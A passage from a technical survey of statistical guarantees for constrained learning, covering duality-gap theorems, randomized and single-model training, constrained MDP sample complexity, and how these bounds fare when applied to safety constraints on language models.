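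|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)  and  Jᵢ(π̂) ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ for every i

The symbols have these meanings:

- ζᵢ is the largest generalization gap in the class for constraint i, and ζ is the largest of these gaps, including the one for the loss.
- ν measures how far Π is from containing all its own averages. For any average of models in Π, some single model in Π must have outputs within ν of it.
- M limits how fast the loss and the costs can change when the model's outputs change.
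- Δ is the total size of the optimal multipliers, taking the largest total among the sample problem and two versions of the problem with exact expectations.

The failure probability is 5δ for one constraint and 32δ for ten. As before, the extra constraints have little effect on ζ.

The first of the proof's three steps considers an idealized problem, in which the developer knows the distribution and can choose any model from the closed convex hull of Π, meaning all averages of its members and the limits of those averages. This problem has zero duality gap. When the loss and costs are convex functions of the model's outputs, this is a standard result of optimization theory. Chamon and colleagues also prove it for non-convex losses in classification, provided that no single input has positive probability. Under that condition, using one model on some inputs and another on the rest can imitate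 a mixture of the two without randomness.

The second step goes back from the hull to Π. Replacing an average with the nearest model in Π changes the loss and each cost by at most Mν. Each change in cost is weighted by its multiplier, so the dual value changes by at most (1 + Δ)Mν.

The third step replaces expectations with sample averages. For fixed multipliers, the sample Lagrangian of every policy is within (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ)ζ of its expected Lagrangian, so the minimum values of the two Lagrangians differ by at most the same amount. This gives the remaining (1 + Δ)ζ. Chamon and colleagues take this step last because taking it first would require uniform convergence over the hull, which may have an infinite VC dimension even if Π does not.

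### Richer models and larger multipliers

A richer model class has a smaller ν because it can approximate averages better, but a larger ζ because it can fit the sample in more ways. With the VC bound above, 100,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, raising the VC dimension from 10 to 1,000 raises ζ from 0.036 to 0.35. Since ν appears only in the bound on the loss, a richer class always loosens this guarantee on the cost. Chamon and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in which simpler models and looser constraints work better when data are scarce.

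The multipliers also affect only the loss bound, however strict the constraint is. An optimal multiplier measures how much the loss would fall if the threshold were slightly looser, so when it is large, small errors in the estimated cost can change the achievable loss a lot.

The multipliers are bounded if some policy meets every threshold with room to spare. Suppose losses lie between 0 and B and a safe policy has a training cost at least ξ below each threshold. Then D̂* is at most that policy's loss minus ξ times the sum of the best multipliers. It is also at least 0, because setting every multiplier to 0 gives a non-negative value. The best multipliers therefore sum to at most B/ξ. For example, a chatbot that refuses everything gives ξ = 0.10 at a threshold of 0.10 if the cost model scores every refusal as 0. With losses between 0 and 1, the multiplier is then at most 10, so a ζ of 0.01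 can contribute up to 0.11 to the error in the loss. With a margin of 0.02, it could contribute up to 0.51.

### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem assumes uniform convergence, so solving the dual problem does not reduce ζ when ζ is too large to be useful. If a developer has measured the final model's training cost, the theorem's cost bound adds nothing to the bound from the previous section.

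The theorem also requires a policy that is strictly feasible both on the sample and in expectation, with each expected cost more than Mν below its threshold. A developer can check the sample condition by finding such a policy, but cannot easily compute ν for a neural network.

The condition that no input has positive probability fails for text. There are only countably many prompts, so some must have positive probability, and common ones such as "hello" clearly do. The convex version of the theorem applies instead, because a policy's average cost is the sum over responses of each response's probability times its cost, which is linear in the probabilities and therefore convex. The same is true of the average reward.

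A more serious problem is the claim that some minimizer of the Lagrangian is feasible on the sample. The claim is correct with one constraint. If every minimizer at the best multiplier had a training cost above the threshold, a slightly larger multiplier would give a higher dual value, so the original multiplier would not be the best.

This argument fails with two constraints, because raising one multiplier may switch training to a model that violates the other constraint. Suppose both thresholds are 0.20. Policy A has costs of 0.30 and 0, and policy B has costs of 0 and 0.30. Both have a loss of 0.1. Let Π contain A, B, and every mixture of A, B and a refusing policy in which the refusing policy handles at least 1% of prompts. Any other mixture of A and B is close to a policy in Π, so ν is small. The refusing policy has a loss of 1 and no cost, which makes the problem strictly feasible.

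For any multipliers, the Lagrangians of A and B average 0.1 − 0.05(λ₁ + λ₂), so at least one is no higher than that. The dual value is therefore highest when both multipliers are 0, where the only minimizers are A and B, and each violates one threshold by 0.10. Π also contains a feasible policy, which mixes 1% refusals with equal shares of A and B. Its loss is 0.109 and both its costs are 0.1485, but it does not minimize the Lagrangian. The dual value of 0.1 is close to the optimum of 0.109, consistent with the loss bound, but the claimed feasible minimizer does not exist. More data would not help, because the failure is not caused by sampling error.

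Even with one constraint, training may not find a feasible minimizer of the Lagrangian when one exists. Both chatbots in the example minimize the Lagrangian at λ = 8/3, but one has a cost of 0.30. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as *primal recovery*. Their guarantee for dual ascent shows only that the final Lagrangian value is close to P*, not that the final model is nearly optimal or even approximately feasible.

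The guarantee also requires many rounds. With one constraint, costs between 0 and 1, and ζ = 0.01, the step size can be at most 0.02. If the best multiplier is 2 and Mν = 0.01, the theorem requires about 10,000 rounds, with the model trained almost to its optimum in each. In practice, Chamon and colleagues update the multipliers once per pass through the data and note that their convergence guarantees no longer apply.

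### Randomizing over the models

There is a simple guarantee for the sequence of models as a whole. Suppose that a system keeps the model from every round and picks one at random for each prompt. Each update adds at least η times the excess training cost to the multiplier, so a multiplier that started at 0 satisfies, after T rounds,

average training cost over the T models ≤ c + λ_T / (ηT)

For example, if λ has reached 2 after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.02, the average training cost is at most 0.01 above the threshold. This holds even if the individual models oscillate or the training in each round is poor. Since uniform convergence applies to every model in the sequence, the mixture's expected cost exceeds the average training cost by at most ζ. Chamon and colleagues prove a bound of this form and use strict feasibility to keep the multipliers from growing.

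An earlier result for fair classifiers also relied on randomization. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) treated training as a two-player game. One player chooses a classifier to minimize the Lagrangian, and the other chooses multipliers, summing to at most Λ, to maximize it. In each round, the multipliers set the weights of the training examples, an ordinary learning algorithm fits a classifier to the weighted examples, and the multipliers of the violated constraints then grow. The output is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

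The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount g by switching to another choice. Suppose that the mixture violates one of its sample constraints by v. The second player could put the whole cap on that constraint and add Λv to the Lagrangian. But near equilibrium, the resulting total can be at most the error rate of the best fair mixture plus 2g, and error rates are at most 1. So v is at most (1 + 2g)/Λ. With probability at least 1 − (number of averages used in the constraints + 1)δ, the true violation of constraint k satisfies

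violation ≤ (1 + 2g)/Λ + sampling error

The sampling error depends on the Rademacher complexity of the classifiers and on the number of examples in each group. It also accounts for loosening the sample thresholds slightly so that the comparison still includes the best fair mixture. Unlike the theorem of Chamon and colleagues, this one has no ν, because the algorithm can use mixtures.

Keeping the violation small can take a lot of computation. Λ must be about 100 to keep the optimization part of the violation near 0.01. If the classifier has to accept two groups at equal rates and g = 0.01, the worst-case formula gives an upper limit of 2.6 billion rounds. Agarwal and colleagues show that matching the usual 1/√n sampling error takes at most on the order of n² rounds, where n is the number of examples.

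They tested the method on four datasets, holding back a quarter of each for testing. It matched or beat three other fairness methods in most comparisons. They also tried a simpler alternative that trains one classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers and keeps the one with the best trade-off. This alternative sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but came very close to the randomized version on the test data. However, the grid becomes impractical with more groups. Requiring equal error rates across four groups, for example, would take a grid with six dimensions.

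Later work such as *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the randomized method to problems with more than two classes. But storage is an obstacle for large networks. *FIFA* (2022), which proposes a training method for fairness on imbalanced data, recommends the grid instead for this reason. A thousand versions of a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take up 14 terabytes.

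The system must also keep randomizing after deployment. A developer who draws one model from the mixture and uses it for every prompt loses the guarantee. In the two-chatbot example, one in three such developers would deploy the chatbot with a cost of 0.30.

### Using a single model

Developers nearly always deploy one model, usually the last one training produces. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, asked when this is safe. They bounded the constraint violation of every minimizer of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, so the bound holds whichever minimizer training finds.

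Their main additional assumption is that the loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The Lagrangian then has exactly one minimizer over the hull of Π, and at the right multipliers that minimizer meets every constraint. If Π is close to its hull, all the Lagrangian's minimizers within Π must have nearly the same costs. In the example with policies A and B, the loss was linear, so two very different policies could both be minimizers.

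Expected reward is also linear in the response probabilities and does not satisfy this assumption. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model, as many RLHF methods do, supplies the missing curvature. The theorem has further conditions. The losses and costs must be smooth and the costs convex, some model must be strictly safer than both the thresholds and the minimizers, and no constraint may be redundant near the optimum. Under these conditions, the expected costs of every minimizer differ from those of the ideal solution by at most

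M [1 + κ(1 + Δ)] √( 2mMν(1 + Σᵢ λᵢ) / μ )

where μ is the curvature of the loss and κ measures how well-conditioned the problem is. The ideal solution meets every threshold, so this also limits the violation. More capacity now helps with the constraint itself, because the bound shrinks with ν. But it shrinks only with the square root. If there is one constraint and M, κ, μ, Δ and the multiplier all equal 1, the bound is 6√ν. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 then requires ν below 0.00007.

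This analysis assumes exact expectations. Elenter and colleagues leave the error from minimizing a sample Lagrangian to future work, so their result is not yet a finite-sample bound. Adding ζ to the formula would not be enough, because sampling error also changes the multipliers. They also prove a version for approximate training with noisy cost estimates, but it applies to the round with the highest dual value, which may not be the last. That round is difficult to identify because the dual value depends on the exact minimum of the Lagrangian.

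Their experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. They trained a small neural network whose predictions had to stay nearly the same on average when someone changed a defendant's recorded gender or race. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint on 85% of the iterations shown. (The conference poster by Elenter and colleagues gives 82%.) It violated each constraint but one 30% to 45% of the time. But the violations were mostly small, and the last model had about the same accuracy and fairness as a random mixture of the models from different iterations.

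They then varied the model's capacity by compressing the input to between 2 and 23 features with a fixed random projection. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the number of features grew, which supports the prediction that richer models oscillate less. However, the projection changes how much information the model receives as well as how many functions it can represent, and they tested only one small network on one dataset. The sweep also measures the size of oscillations during training, so it does not show that richer models generalize better.

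In an earlier experiment on the same dataset, Chamon and colleagues required that the predicted rate of reoffending in each racial group be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, the final model's rate for African-American defendants was 1.5 points above the overall rate, which was half a point over the limit but far below the gap of about 14 points for an unconstrained model. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* also reports feasible models after replacing full training rounds with single gradient steps, although its theorem covers only an average over the rounds.

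### Removing the duality gap

*AL-CoLe* instead uses an *augmented* Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the two-chatbot example, a steep enough penalty makes the useful chatbot worse than the refusing one, which becomes the only minimizer, and the gap disappears. With an ordinary multiplier, any weight high enough to rule out the useful chatbot pushes the dual value below its maximum.

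This removes the fixed error Mν from the bound on the loss. Under its assumptions, the method also converges to a model that is feasible and optimal on the sample, without averaging or randomization. On COMPAS, the multipliers oscillated less than in ordinary dual ascent, and the last model was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed with the defendant's gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

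*AL-CoLe* describes the result of its improved theorem as full PACC learnability, but the theorem relies on conditions that depend on the distribution. When the duality gap is zero, solving the empirical problem is the same as solving ECRM, and sampling error alone can make ECRM exclude the best policy. *AL-CoLe* avoids those cases by assuming smoothness in the parameters, well-behaved constraints at the optimum, and finite multipliers for both the empirical problem and the true one. The guarantee also requires minimizing the augmented Lagrangian almost exactly, which is hard to ensure for a neural network.

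### Constraints that hold for almost every input

Boero and colleagues study *pointwise* constraints, which require the cost to stay within the threshold on every input except on a set of probability zero. Each training example has its own multiplier, instead of a single multiplier for the average.

Uniform convergence still provides part of the guarantee. Suppose that, for every model, the fraction of training inputs on which it violates the threshold is within ζ_I of the fraction of all inputs on which it does. A model that meets the threshold on every training input then violates it on at most a fraction ζ_I of all inputs. Among such models, the one with the lowest training loss has an expected loss of at most P* + 2ζ₀, where ζ₀ is the largest gap between any model's training loss and its expected loss.

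Uniform convergence cannot provide a rate at which the loss approaches P* from below. Boero and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single number θ and each input x lies between 0 and 1. The loss is (θ − 1)², and the constraint is θ ≤ x for almost every x. If inputs can be arbitrarily close to 0, the only solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. On a sample, however, θ can be as large as the smallest x drawn, so the loss is too low.

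How quickly this error shrinks depends on how often small inputs occur. When x is uniform, 1,000 samples bring the error below about 0.006 with 95% confidence. If the probability of an input below x instead falls like e^(−1/x) near 0, the corresponding limit is about 0.31 with 1,000 samples and 0.15 with a million. The error shrinks even more slowly for some other distributions, so no single rate covers them all. However, the share of inputs that violate the constraint is only about 0.3% with 1,000 samples. The slow rate therefore matters less to someone who wants violations to be rare than to someone who needs to know the true constrained optimum.

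Boero and colleagues trace the problem to the multipliers. For pointwise constraints, the optimal multiplier at an input is the effect of relaxing the constraint there, divided by the probability of drawing that input. It is large where an input matters a lot but rarely appears in a sample. In the example, all the weight falls on x = 0, so the multiplier is unbounded. If instead no multiplier exceeds some γ, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the error in the dual value is at most

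2ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ is the gap for the cost. An average constraint avoids this difficulty because its single multiplier gives every input the same weight.

When the condition fails, a developer can enforce it by clipping every multiplier at γ during training. This is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit, which tends to relax the constraint on only a few difficult inputs. A lower γ gives a better statistical bound but permits larger violations, and the bound then applies to the relaxed problem instead of the original one.

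For neural networks, the guarantee again contains an error that depends on the richness of the class, and for the dual method it holds only for some minimizer of the Lagrangian. The guarantee also includes the sum of each multiplier times the unused room in its constraint, averaged over the sample. The theory does not bound this term, but a developer can compute it after training. If it is large, the model's own loss may be far from the dual value.

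Boero and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts whether a group of AI agents will solve a programming task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped method lowered the average loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and improved accuracy there by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. The multipliers were larger for the scarcer HumanEval examples, as the theory predicts.

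Applying this to a chatbot would also be difficult because a pointwise constraint limits the policy's average cost on each prompt, and a developer who samples one or two responses per prompt has only a noisy estimate of that average. Sampling more prompts would not improve the estimate for any one prompt.

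## Sample-size theorems for constrained reinforcement learning

The theorems so far treat each prompt as a separate decision. Reinforcement learning also covers agents whose actions change the situations they face later, and its standard model for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At every step, the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward, incurs a cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. A reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The agent must maximize its expected total discounted reward while keeping its expected total discounted cost within a threshold. If each cost lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most H = 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

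### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples a learner needs when S and A are small. Their learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. It has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. (They write the constraint as a second reward that must reach a minimum, which is equivalent.)

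They study two goals. Both require a reward within ε of the best policy that meets the threshold. *Relaxed feasibility* allows the expected cost to exceed the threshold by up to ε, as PACC learnability does. *Strict feasibility* allows no violation. Up to constants and logarithms, the sample sizes are

relaxed: S·A·H³ / ε²

strict: S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ξ²)

where ξ is the Slater margin, measured here in expected total cost.

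The relaxed rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a constraint with some tolerance adds little to the number of samples needed. The strict rate is larger by a factor of (H/ξ)². This factor is 156 if the Slater margin is 8% of the largest possible cost, and 2,500 if it is 2%. With 100 states, ten actions, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the formulas give 4 million samples for the relaxed goal and 400 million for the strict one. The constants in the proofs multiply both figures by several thousand or more.

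The algorithm samples every state–action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated CMDP by dual ascent. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. For the relaxed goal, it first loosens the threshold by 3ε/8 so that sampling error does not exclude the best policy. Cannon and colleagues loosened their false-alarm limit for the same reason.

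Vaswani and colleagues avoid a union bound over all A^S deterministic policies, which would add a factor of about S to the sample size. Every policy that dual ascent produces is optimal for some value of the multiplier, so they round the multiplier to a grid and apply the union bound to the grid, which adds only a logarithmic factor. They also perturb the rewards slightly at random so that each state has a clear best action for every multiplier on the grid.

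For the strict goal, the algorithm tightens the threshold by Δ, and the estimated cost must be accurate to about Δ. Tightening reduces reward in proportion to Δ times the best multiplier, which can be as large as about H/ξ by the same argument that gave B/ξ for Lagrangian training. Keeping the reward loss below ε therefore requires a Δ of about εξ/H. Replacing ε with εξ/H in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

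For long horizons and small ε, no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues show this by constructing SA + 1 problems that differ only in the transition probability of one state–action pair. An error of εξ/H in the estimated cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and choosing another policy can reduce the reward by ε. Any algorithm that achieves the strict goal on all these problems needs as many samples as the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors.

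In the example of the two chatbots, the useful one had an expected cost of exactly 0.10, so strict feasibility could not be combined with near-optimality. A CMDP makes the combination possible because it allows random mixtures. If the developer knows both costs to within 0.001, refusing a random 2% of prompts keeps the expected cost within the threshold and lowers the reward of 0.8 by only 0.016. The developer also needs to know roughly how large ξ is, and Vaswani and colleagues show that about SAH³/ξ² further samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

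Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains both rates for an agent that has no simulator and must learn by acting. When the agent maximizes its average reward per step instead of a discounted total, the strict sample size still grows with 1/(ε²ξ²), according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025). With several constraints, a single policy must leave room under all of them, so *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin as the most room any policy can leave under its tightest constraint.

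### Replacing states with features

All of these results assume a finite table of states and actions, and the total number of samples grows with the size of the table. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, remove this dependence for problems with a linear structure. They assume a known list of d features for each state–action pair, such that the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state are all linear in the features. The sample sizes become

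relaxed: d²H⁴ / ε²

strict: d²H⁶ / (ε²ξ²)

The number of states can now be infinite. The learner samples only about d state–action pairs, chosen so that their features represent all the others well. The relaxed rate is within a factor of H of the lower bound for unconstrained linear problems. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on d, ε and ξ is optimal.

They also prove a result for any method of solving unconstrained problems. Suppose that the method and the cost estimates each have an error of at most f, in suitable units. Dual ascent then loses at most 4f of reward and exceeds the threshold by at most 6f. To avoid any violation, it tightens the threshold by 4f, which raises the maximum loss of reward to 16fH/ξ. Ruling out violations again loses a factor of H/ξ in accuracy, whichever solver the learner uses.

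### Text as a decision process

A language model fits the definition of a CMDP if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the number of states is finite because the vocabulary and the context window are finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of 100 tokens, so a theorem that requires samples from every state gives no useful guarantee for such a model.

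The linear theorem does not help either, at least if its assumption has to hold exactly. In text generation, each pair of a text and a next token always produces a longer text that no other pair produces. The probability distributions for different pairs are therefore linearly independent, so d must be at least the number of pairs. A neural network may still have useful features for predicting cost, but the theorem also requires the transitions to be linear in those features.

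These theorems also address uncertainty about transitions, which text generation does not have. The developer already knows that the next state is the old text with the new token attached. Only the distribution of prompts is unknown, so it is more natural to treat the whole response as a single action. The problem then has one step per prompt, and future states no longer matter. A table of all prompts and responses is still far too large, so a useful bound has to depend on something other than its size.

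In an idealized case, the trained policy can depend on the training prompts through the multiplier λ alone. Suppose that the reward and cost models can score any response, and that training includes a penalty of weight β for departing from the original model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, use the known formula for the best policy at a fixed λ, which multiplies the original probability of each response by exp((r − λC)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula treats every prompt separately, so the training prompts affect only the choice of λ. If the developer rounds λ to one of 1,000 values fixed in advance, the policy class has 1,000 members. By the union bound, 1,981 prompts then give ε = 0.05 at δ = 0.05.

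A trained network only approximates this formula. It may follow the formula closely on the training prompts but poorly on others, and its errors depend on which prompts it was trained on. The developer therefore has to consider every policy that training could have produced.

### Budgets and policy classes

*Resourceful Contextual Bandits* (2014) studies budgeted decisions with an arbitrary fixed policy class Π. In each round, an algorithm sees a context, such as a customer's profile, chooses one of K actions, and observes the reward and the amount of each resource the action used. It stops when any budget runs out. The benchmark is the highest total reward obtainable by picking a policy from Π before each round, which allows mixtures of policies.

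Regret is the expected reward lost relative to that benchmark. With T rounds and budgets proportional to T, the best algorithms have regret per round that shrinks roughly as √(K·ln|Π|/T). This rate does not depend on the number of states, and it includes ln|Π|, as the union bound did. With ten actions, a million policies and a tolerance of 0.05, about 55,000 rounds are needed, ignoring constants. The factor K arises because the algorithm observes only the action it took. A developer with a cost model can score any response to a prompt, which removes the factor K but not ln|Π|.

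These budgets limit the cost the algorithm actually incurs while it learns, whereas an expected-cost constraint limits J(π), the policy's average cost on new prompts.

As with CMDPs, assuming linear structure can remove a bound's dependence on the size of the policy class. Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, assume that each action's expected reward and consumption are linear in its features. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) gives a bound for this setting when Π contains every possible policy, and it depends on the number of features and resources instead of |Π|.

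*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) studies a budget that, like a cost threshold, applies after the decision. A government wants to choose who is eligible for a welfare program to maximize the benefit without overspending. It must estimate the cost of each eligibility rule from an experiment, because some eligible people never enroll and others need expensive care. The obvious method, which is equivalent to ECRM, picks the rule with the highest estimated benefit among those whose estimated cost is within budget.

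Sun proves that this method can fail at any sample size. In an example of the kind used in the proof, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone benefits equally, and the government chooses an income cutoff. People with incomes below 0.2 or above 0.5 cost 1 with probability one half, and those in between cost nothing. With a budget of 0.10 per member of the population, the best cutoff is 0.5. On about half of all samples, however, people below 0.2 already appear to cost more than 0.10, so the method sets the cutoff just below 0.2 and loses about 60% of the benefit. On the other half, it sets the cutoff slightly above 0.5 and overspends. A larger sample reduces the amount overspent, but not the loss of benefit or the frequency of either error.

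Sun shows that no method can be both uniformly feasible and uniformly optimal over a rich enough set of distributions. A method is uniformly feasible if its worst-case probability of exceeding the budget, over the set, goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly optimal if its worst-case probability of falling short of the best benefit achievable within the budget by more than any fixed amount also goes to zero. The proof starts from a distribution where the best rule uses up the budget exactly and no rule that costs less comes close to its benefit. There are then nearby distributions where the same rule slightly exceeds the budget, and n samples cannot reliably distinguish them from the original.

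This does not contradict the strict-feasibility theorem for CMDPs. Sun considers only deterministic eligibility rules, so the government cannot save a little money by turning away a few applicants at random. Mixtures of rules make such small savings possible when the Slater margin is positive. But the sample size needed for strict feasibility grows without limit as the margin shrinks, so even with mixtures no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

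Sun offers two alternatives, each with one of the two properties. The first tightens the budget in proportion to the standard error of the estimated cost and is uniformly feasible if the permitted error probability goes to zero slowly. The second maximizes the benefit minus a fixed multiple of any overspending and is uniformly optimal. Its objective has the same form as the penalty of Pandit and colleagues.

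Simulations with data from a health insurance experiment in Oregon show how much the choice of method matters. Each of 500 simulated samples contained 10,135 people, and the rules could set different income cutoffs for households with different numbers of children. The obvious method overspent in 35.4% of samples and lost 6% of the achievable benefit on average. (The 35.4% comes from Sun's results table; the text says 19.4%.) The tightened budget reduced overspending to 8% of samples but lost 60% of the achievable benefit. The method with a penalty overspent in 79.6% of samples and gained 2% more benefit than the best rule within budget.

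The 8% exceeds the 5% that the tightening was meant to allow. Sun's guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no sample size above which the 5% holds. The Hoeffding and union bounds hold at every sample size, but they are usually more conservative.

### Which error a guarantee covers

Many papers on constrained training prove that the violation is small without proving anything about a finite sample of prompts. A theorem may cover only one of the reasons a policy can exceed its threshold: the optimizer stopped too early, an update relied on an approximation, the learned cost differs from the true one, or the prompts were unrepresentative.

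Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is the best-known example of a bound on the error from an update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate the cost of a new policy using the states that the old policy visited. The estimate is good only if the two policies are similar, so each update stays within a *trust region*. It limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to some D. If the update solves its problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

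J(π) ≤ c + √(2D) · γa / (1 − γ)²

Here a is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing the next action with the new policy. With γ = 0.99, D = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the bound allows the policy to exceed the threshold by up to 140. When costs lie between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous because the total cost cannot exceed 100. Achiam and colleagues nevertheless report that CPO enforced the constraints in their tests on simulated robots.

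When a chatbot's whole response is one action, there are no later states, so γ is 0 and the bound gives J(π) ≤ c with no excess. This bound assumes that the developer knows the average costs exactly, so it leaves out all the error from estimating them with a finite sample.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that their bounds, like those of CPO, leave out errors from estimating costs on sampled trajectories. Their theorem on violations during training covers only the trust-region error. Their method limits the probability of a high total cost instead of the average total cost, so low-cost outcomes can't offset a large number of high-cost ones. If the total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that it reaches c to σ²/(σ² + (c − μ)²), provided that μ is below c. To guarantee a probability of at most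 5% with this inequality, μ must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below c.

Pandit and colleagues claim in their fixed-penalty theorem that if rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty weight is at least R/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε. The weight must actually be at least 2R/ε, although R/ε is enough if rewards cannot be negative. For example, take R = 1, ε = 0.05 and a weight of 20, and suppose there are only two policies. The first has a reward of 1 and exceeds the threshold by 0.09, and the second has a reward of −1 and meets the threshold. Their penalized scores are −0.8 and −1, so the first policy is optimal even though it exceeds the threshold by more than 0.05. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight that they do not calculate from R. Even with the correct weight, the theorem covers only the exact optimum under the learned cost,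 with exact averages over prompts.

Du and colleagues' theorem covers more kinds of error. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. In each of K rounds, the method trains a policy, draws new prompts, and has people judge whether the policy's responses are safe. It then updates the multiplier. After the last round, it returns one of the K policies at random. The bound on the constraint violation has one term for optimization, which shrinks like 1/√K, and two for the finite numbers of prompts and human judgments. Other terms account for learning rewards and costs from a finite set of comparisons.

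Those last terms make the bound vacuous for a real language model. They contain the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses, and they depend on how well the comparisons cover the responses the policy generates. For a response that never appears in the data, as is true of nearly every long response, the coverage term is at least as large as the maximum cost. Du and colleagues also analyze a version that collects comparisons during training, which removes the dependence on coverage but not on the number of prompt–response pairs.

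The experiments used a simpler method than the theorem describes. One version kept the multiplier fixed, and the other updated it using an existing cost model instead of new human judgments. The good results on two datasets therefore support the training objective but not the bound.

Chen and colleagues require every policy that produces responses during training to meet the constraints, including policies tried only to find a better direction. They start from a policy known to be safe and add the logarithm of each safety margin to the objective. The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the threshold. In each round, people judge responses to newly drawn prompts. The algorithm estimates the margins from these judgments, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and takes a step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

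Under their assumptions, all the policies are safe with high probability. One assumption is that the developer knows how the probability of a "safe" verdict depends on the underlying safety score. The theorem covers both finite prompts and noisy human judgments, and the number of prompts needed to estimate the margins does not depend on the number of parameters d. The number needed to find a good direction does, because the method compares responses before and after small random changes to the parameters. In total, it requires on the order of

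ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments

where a trajectory is one sampled response or dialogue. Chen and colleagues describe the leading terms as independent of d. That is true as ε goes to zero, but the first term for trajectories is larger only when ε is below 1/d³. With seven billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 3 × 10³⁴.

They tested the method on a language model with three billion parameters but trained only eight parameters, in a small added component. The estimated safety margin never became negative in these runs. A primal-dual method violated the constraint in 43.5% of its iterations but reached a higher final helpfulness score (2.94 against 2.74). Each run of 300 iterations used about 157 million simulated human judgments, counting one safety constraint.

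The table shows which errors each theorem includes.

| Work | Optimization | Trust-region step | Learned cost | Finitely many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | No, assumes exact updates | Yes | No | No |
| Tangri and Calliess | No, assumes exact updates | Yes | No | No |
| Pandit and colleagues | Only the error from a finite penalty | Not used | No | No |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Not used | Yes, but vacuous for long text | Yes, with new prompts each round |
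| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Not used | No cost model; covers noise in human judgments | Yes, with new prompts each round |

The last column does not depend on the policy class because each round uses new prompts. If the developer draws prompts only after fixing the policy for a round, the bound for a single policy applies, and a union bound over rounds covers the whole run. For costs between 0 and 1, keeping the error of every cost estimate below 0.05 for 300 rounds takes 1,740 prompts per round at δ = 0.05, or 522,000 in total.

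Safe RLHF instead reuses its prompts, so from the second pass on, the policy depends on the prompts used to measure its cost. None of the five theorems covers that dependence.

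## The bounds evaluated at the size of a language model

A model stored on a computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, so the union bound for a finite class applies to any language model, even when training reuses prompts.

### Counting parameters

A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 7 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits to write down. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so

ln|Π| = 1.12 × 10¹¹ × ln 2 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁰

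Suppose the developer has 100,000 training prompts, costs lie between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. The term ln(1/δ) is only 3 and makes no difference. The bound on the generalization gap is

ε = √( 7.8 × 10¹⁰ / 200,000 ) ≈ 620

The theorem therefore guarantees that the expected cost is at most 620 plus the training cost. Since no expected cost can exceed 1, this bound holds for every policy, including one that refuses everything and one that has memorized its training prompts. It provides no evidence about whether the model will meet its constraint on new prompts.

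Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 16 trillion prompts, and even getting it below 1 would take 39 billion. With 100,000 prompts, the bound gives an ε of 0.05 only for models of at most 717 bits, or 44 parameters.

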